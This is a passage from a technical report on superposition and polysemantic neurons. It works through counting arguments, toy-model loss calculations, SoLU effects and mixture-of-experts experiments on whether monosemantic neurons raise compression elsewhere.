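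For example, this can happen in a layer of eight neurons where one feature gives a single neuron a value of 4 and another gives four neurons a value of 2 each. Both activation vectors have a length of 4.

| Active feature | Length before SoLU | Length after SoLU | Length after layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Spread over four neurons | 4 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

SoLU shrinks the spread-out feature to less than a quarter of its length. But layer normalisation gives both vectors the same length again, so later layers can still use either feature.

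If both features are active, the single neuron has a value of 2.5 after SoLU, while the other four have values of only 0.17 each. Someone looking for the strongest activations would notice the first feature and could easily miss the second. Layer normalisation scales both up by the same factor, and larger weights in the next layer can make up the remaining difference. Counting readable neurons can therefore make a layer look better understood than it is.

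Results from other activation functions may not apply to SoLU. Jermyn and colleagues tried SoLU in their networks, but it behaved so differently from ReLU and GELU that they stopped the experiments without clear results.

It can also be hard to tell whether a neuron in a language model is polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that common measures can confuse unrelated features with different meanings of the same word. For example, a neuron that detects the word "bank" would respond to passages about rivers and about money. A measure based on the topics of those passages would count two concepts, although the neuron may represent only the word itself.

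## Must monosemantic neurons raise compression elsewhere?

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, giving some features neurons of their own leaves less room for the others. It seems to follow that making some neurons monosemantic must compress the other features more. This argument has four premises:

- The task has more features than the layer has dimensions.
- The layer keeps representing all of them.
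- The layer's width stays the same.
- Each monosemantic neuron takes a whole dimension.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows by counting. But any of them can fail, and "elsewhere" can mean several different places.

### The counting argument

A strictly monosemantic neuron receives nothing from any feature except its own, so every other feature's direction has a zero entry on that neuron's axis. If s features each have such a neuron, the other n − s directions must fit into the remaining m − s dimensions. The number of features per dimension among them is (n − s)/(m − s), which exceeds the original ratio by

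(n − s)/(m − s) − n/m = s(n − m) / (m(m − s)).

This difference is positive whenever n is greater than m and s is between 0 and m. If n equals m, the difference is zero, and monosemantic neurons don't raise the compression of the other features.

Suppose a layer has 40 neurons and represents 100 features. If 20 of the neurons are monosemantic, each for a different feature, the other 80 features must share the remaining 20 dimensions. The ratio of features to dimensions is 2.5 for the whole layer but 4 for the features that share. By the earlier bound, 100 directions of length 1 in 40 dimensions have a total squared overlap of at least 100 × 60/40 = 150, an average of 1.5 per feature. For 80 directions in 20 dimensions, the minimum is 80 × 60/20 = 240, an average of 3 per feature. To keep the ratio at 2.5 for the sharing features, the layer would have to drop 30 of them or gain 12 neurons.

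This comparison starts from a layer in which all the features share the dimensions equally. If a feature already has a capacity of 0.9, giving it a whole dimension takes only 0.1 of a dimension from the others.

### What a dedicated dimension costs

The six-feature example from the quadratic model shows how tighter packing affects the loss. It has three dimensions and equally important features with p = 0.1, so κ is 18. The figures below were calculated for this report using the loss formula of Scherlis and colleagues, not measured in trained networks.

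| Arrangement | Dimensions | Capacity of each sharing feature | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six share | 3 | 0.5 | 10.7 |
| One dedicated, five share | 3 | 0.4 | 12.75 |
| Two dedicated, four share | 3 | 0.25 | 17.7 |
| One dedicated, four share, one dropped | 3 | 0.5 | 24.2 |
| Three dedicated, three dropped | 3 | none share | 51 |
| One dedicated, five share | 4 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| All six share | 4 | 0.67 | 5.7 |

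Giving one feature its own dimension removes its loss of 1.79 but raises the loss of each of the other five from 1.79 to 2.55, so the total rises by 19%. The network could avoid compressing the other five further by dropping one of them, which leaves the remaining four with a capacity of 0.5 each, but the dropped feature alone has a loss of 17. Giving three features their own dimensions ends sharing but raises the total loss to almost five times its original value.

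Adding a fourth dimension gives every feature more capacity than it had at the start, even with one dimension dedicated to a single feature. The loss would still be slightly lower if all six features shared the four dimensions equally.

The extra loss also depends on which feature gets the dimension. In the three-dimensional layer, the extra loss is 2.0 if that feature is as important as the others and 0.6 if it is 1.5 times as important. The extra loss is zero if the feature is at least 2.125 times as important, because the best network would give it a dimension anyway. The other five features have a capacity of 0.4 each in all these cases, so tighter packing doesn't always raise the loss above the lowest the network could achieve.

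### When the premises fail

A layer with too few dimensions for its features may drop one instead of compressing it further. Suppose one of the six features matters less than the others. With three dimensions to share, the best network drops it if its relative importance is at most 0.18. If another feature has a dimension to itself, this threshold rises to 0.21. A feature whose importance falls between these values is then dropped, so fewer features have to share the remaining dimensions. When features are sparse, the threshold is close to zero, so almost every feature is worth keeping.

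Adding neurons is a more general solution. Jermyn and colleagues could give nearly every feature its own neuron because their main networks had 1,024 neurons for 512 features. Features outnumbered the input dimensions but not the hidden neurons, so the counting argument didn't apply to the hidden layer. The argument doesn't apply to incidental polysemanticity either, because other neurons are empty and a feature could move to one without displacing another feature.

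More neurons normally mean more weights, but this may be avoidable. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into several sub-neurons with fewer connections each, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On symbolic Boolean tasks, polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, especially where each neuron had represented many features. Splitting the connections at random worked almost as well. By contrast, removing connections at random made the feature decoder of Jermyn and colleagues less efficient. The tasks differ, so neither result settles how many more weights extra neurons require.

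Correlated features also weaken the argument, because the number of features can overstate how much a layer has to store. If 100 features form 40 groups, and the members of each group always have equal values, 40 neurons can store everything exactly, one for each group. Each neuron counts as monosemantic only if one regards its group as a single feature. With weaker correlations, merging features loses some information about each.

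A layer might also have unused capacity. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, with one midway between the other two, the outer features have capacities of 2/3 each and the middle one has 1/2, which leaves 1/6 of a dimension unused. If one of the outer features takes a whole dimension and the other two features form an antipodal pair in the remaining one, the capacities become 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The dedicated feature gains 1/3 of a dimension, but the others lose only 1/6 between them. Spare capacity therefore reduces the loss to the other features, but the ratio of sharing features to the dimensions they share still rises, from 1.5 to 2. The toy models that Ivanov and colleagues trained had little spare capacity.

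The counting argument is about compression, not loss, so it is compatible with the equal-loss results of Jermyn and colleagues. In networks with 16 to 128 neurons, far fewer than the 512 features, negative starting biases produced more monosemantic neurons with no measurable increase in loss. Suppose half the neurons in a layer of 128 were monosemantic, each for a different feature, and the layer still represented all 512 features. The other 64 neurons would then hold 448 features, or seven each instead of the original average of four. Equal loss could mean that this tighter packing did little harm, or that the network represented fewer features but represented them better. The number of monosemantic neurons and the total loss aren't enough to tell which happened.

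In a trained language model, even the number of features is uncertain. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 directions, and the paper focused on one with 4,096. If each direction counted as a feature, these three sizes would give 1, 8 and 256 features per dimension. If 100 of the neurons were monosemantic, the remaining features would share 412 dimensions, and the ratio would stay at 1, rise from 8 to 9.7, or rise from 256 to 318. Researchers choose the number of directions, so it can't show which ratio is right. Some features might also be curves or circles instead of single directions, and then it would be wrong to count one dimension per feature.

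### Where the compression could go

The counting argument implies that the extra compression occurs in the other neurons of the same layer. It also applies to features whose directions don't line up with any neuron. If s neurons are strictly monosemantic, those directions have zero entries on all s axes, so these features must fit within the remaining neurons.

The argument that monosemantic neurons raise compression elsewhere assumes that each one's feature takes up a whole dimension. That assumption is false if the neurons are only nearly monosemantic. In a wide layer, a feature can produce an activation vector of substantial length while contributing only a small value to each neuron. For example, a feature that contributes 0.03 to each of 1,000 neurons produces a vector of length 0.95. A researcher looking at one neuron at a time could miss this feature completely, and each neuron would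 then seem to represent a single feature even though it also carried part of another.

Elhage and colleagues found a related pattern in their absolute-value networks. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from the primary feature, while weaker ones come from a mixture. The researchers note that neurons in language models often look similar, in that their strongest activations have a clear meaning but weaker ones have other meanings.

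In their example of this arrangement, a neuron has incoming weights of 2 for the primary feature and −1/2 for the secondary feature, and outgoing weights of 1/2 and 2 respectively. If the primary feature has the value 1, the neuron's activation is 2. This gives the correct output of 1 for the primary feature but a false output of 4 for the secondary feature, which another neuron suppresses. If the secondary feature has the value −1, the activation is 0.5. This gives the correct output of 1 for the secondary feature and a false output of only 0.25 for the primary feature. The primary feature therefore receives little interference, even though it shares the neuron.

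With the activation function SoLU, some features became easier to read from single neurons, while others remained compressed at small magnitudes in directions not aligned with neurons. Readable neurons can therefore coexist with hidden features. Showing that the readable neurons caused more compression would require knowing how many features the layer held with an ordinary activation function.

A neuron can also look monosemantic because the inputs used to test it leave out its other features. Features that occur together tend to have orthogonal directions, so a layer may show almost no interference on a narrow range of inputs, such as text on one subject. Elhage and colleagues warn that low interference on such inputs isn't enough to support claims about safety, which have to cover all inputs.

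Nearly every feature in the feature decoders of Jermyn and colleagues had a neuron of its own, so the 65 neurons that remained polysemantic don't hold features displaced by the monosemantic neurons in the same layer. The networks with the most monosemantic neurons also had far fewer polysemantic ones than the alternatives with equal loss.

Each layer has its own width, so the counting argument applies to each layer separately. In the re-projector from the same experiments, fixed random matrices determine the input and the target output, both with eight features per dimension, so monosemantic neurons between them don't affect either ratio. In a network where every layer is trained, neighbouring layers could adapt, but the counting argument can't be used to predict whether they would become more or less compressed.

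### Could a network do without superposition?

Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition from a network with a fixed number of neurons would greatly reduce its performance. They pointed out that language models have information about people as obscure as some of the researchers, whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million. A network that gave every such feature its own neuron would have to be much larger. The researchers still thought networks without superposition might be feasible, partly because superposition in their models seemed to begin at a sharp boundary. If it did, superposition would be completely absent under some conditions, whereas a gradual decline might never reach zero.

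Such conditions can raise the loss or be impractical to create. In the six-feature example, dropping half the features eliminates superposition but makes the loss nearly five times as high. Making the features dense enough would also stop sharing from helping, but how often features occur depends on the data, which designers of a language model can't freely change. The boundaries can also be gradual. In the quadratic model with sparse features, capacity rises smoothly with importance. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a sharp change as the average number of active features approached the number of input dimensions, but found that networks moved gradually from mostly monosemantic to mostly polysemantic neurons.

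Their other reason was that real networks are limited by computation rather than by the number of neurons, and dedicated neurons would add little computation in an ideal mixture-of-experts model. Suppose two independent features are each active in 1% of inputs. A neuron that serves both is active in 1.99% of inputs, while two dedicated neurons have a combined rate of 2%. The difference of 0.01 percentage points comes from inputs in which both features are active.

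The preliminary comparisons behind this argument measured how much an arrangement reduces the loss relative to how often its neurons are active. Shi and colleagues object that Elhage and colleagues gave neither a method nor numbers for these comparisons.

A calculation for the antipodal pair supports their conclusion that superposition falls short of dedicated dimensions but approaches them in the limit. It assumes feature values between 0 and 1, as in the ReLU autoencoder, and a bias that supplies the average of any dropped feature. A dedicated dimension is active with probability p and reduces the loss by p/3 − p²/4. The antipodal pair is active with probability 2p − p² and reduces the loss by 2(p/3 − p²/4) − p²/3.

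| p | Loss reduction per activation, dedicated | Loss reduction per activation, pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| 0.01 | 0.331 | 0.331 |

Dedicated dimensions are better at every p below 1, but the advantage is tiny when features are rare, about 0.004% at p = 0.01. Penalizing only active neurons would therefore remove the main advantage of superposition but create little training pressure against it. For features as rare as the names of little-known people, whether the network uses superposition might depend on other factors, such as the starting weights.

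### Tests with mixture-of-experts models

Elhage and colleagues predicted that real mixture-of-experts models, which divide neurons into blocks called experts, would have less superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction in small models. Each expert was a ReLU autoencoder, and a trained router selected which experts to run.

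In the main comparison, the data had 100 equally important features. An ordinary, or dense, model with 20 dimensions competed with models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model had the most features per dimension at a given sparsity. The ratio was lower in the mixture models and fell as the number of experts grew, to about one feature per dimension or less. (Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" for features that don't overlap with others, whether or not they line up with neurons, so their results concern superposition rather than individual neurons.)

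The way they calculated the ratio may explain part of the decline. Their formula weights each expert and then divides by the number of experts that run at once, which was one, two and five in the models with 4, 10 and 20 experts. They describe the weight both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average share of the output, which are the same only when one expert runs at a time. If they used the share of the output, the ratio is too low by a factor of two in the model with 10 experts and five in the model with 20. The model with four experts doesn't have this problem, but it also had less superposition than the dense model.

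The mixture models had less superposition, but the dense model had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity. The gap was roughly 0.03 to 0.08 and narrowed as the number of experts grew. This doesn't fit well with the abstract's suggestion that such models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". However, the comparison matched the total number of dimensions, whereas Elhage and colleagues' argument is about computation. The mixture models used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on each input, so they did much less computation than the dense model.

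In another set of experiments, the active part stayed the same size, not counting the small router, and the average loss fell as experts were added. This supports the argument about computation. But these models had only two or three features, and some results were erratic, which Chaudhari and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training mixture models. The sharp boundaries in the dense models' phase diagrams disappeared once there was more than one expert. Less superposition therefore came with more gradual transitions, whereas Elhage and colleagues had based their hope on sharp ones.

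Dividing features among experts prevents features in different experts from interfering, but it can introduce another error. If only one expert runs and an input activates two features in different experts, the output will be missing one of those features. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a theoretical model that avoids this by using a separate expert for every possible combination of active features. With 100 features and five active at once, it would need about 75 million experts.

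The trained experts were far from this ideal. Across 100 models, each with 100 features and ten ten-dimensional experts, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of overlap, and the average was about 0.7 such features per expert. Initializing the router to assign each expert a different set of features raised the average to about one.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also provides some evidence from language models, by comparing how well classifiers can detect a concept from a few neurons in dense and mixture-of-experts models. In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often almost as good as a larger set, while single neurons in the dense models did much worse. The study treats this as a sign of less superposition in the mixture-of-experts models. The result fits the prediction, but single neurons in the dense models would also perform badly if the features were orthogonal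 but not aligned with individual neurons. The test doesn't count how many features either kind of model represents, so it can't show whether the remaining features are more tightly packed.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Elhage and colleagues also thought that a network without superposition would be useful for research even if it performed poorly, because its known features could serve as a reference for studying ordinary networks. Anthropic researchers spent considerable time trying to build one, but by 2023 Bricken and colleagues had concluded that the approach had a more basic problem than poor performance. Individual neurons were still polysemantic even in models where they had eliminated superposition by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time.

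In one example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token.

If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on and divides its prediction equally among the other three when it is off. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, two tokens remain possible in either state, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, although it doesn't distinguish A from B. Making this neuron monosemantic would increase the loss without compressing anything elsewhere, since there are no other neurons.

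The preference can be much stronger with more features. In this set-up, a neuron that is on with probability q reduces the loss by

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is greatest when q is 1/2. With 100 equally common features, a neuron that responds to one of them reduces the loss by 0.06, while a neuron that responds to 50 of them reduces it by 0.69. The best single neuron is therefore the one that responds to half the features, whatever they have in common.

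If the loss is squared error instead of cross-entropy, the two neurons in the four-feature example do equally well, with an average squared error of 0.5 in the predicted probabilities. If A occurs 40% of the time and the others 20% each, the neuron that responds only to A has the lower error, 0.40 against 0.47. Toy models trained on squared error can therefore make monosemantic neurons look easier to achieve than they are in language models, which train on cross-entropy. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture can't make language models fully monosemantic.

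The example doesn't support a conclusion that strong. If the model had three neurons, with at most one active at a time, it could use one each for A, B and C and recognise D when all three are off. Every neuron would be monosemantic and the loss would be zero. The example shows that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, but only because the model has too few neurons to distinguish the features.
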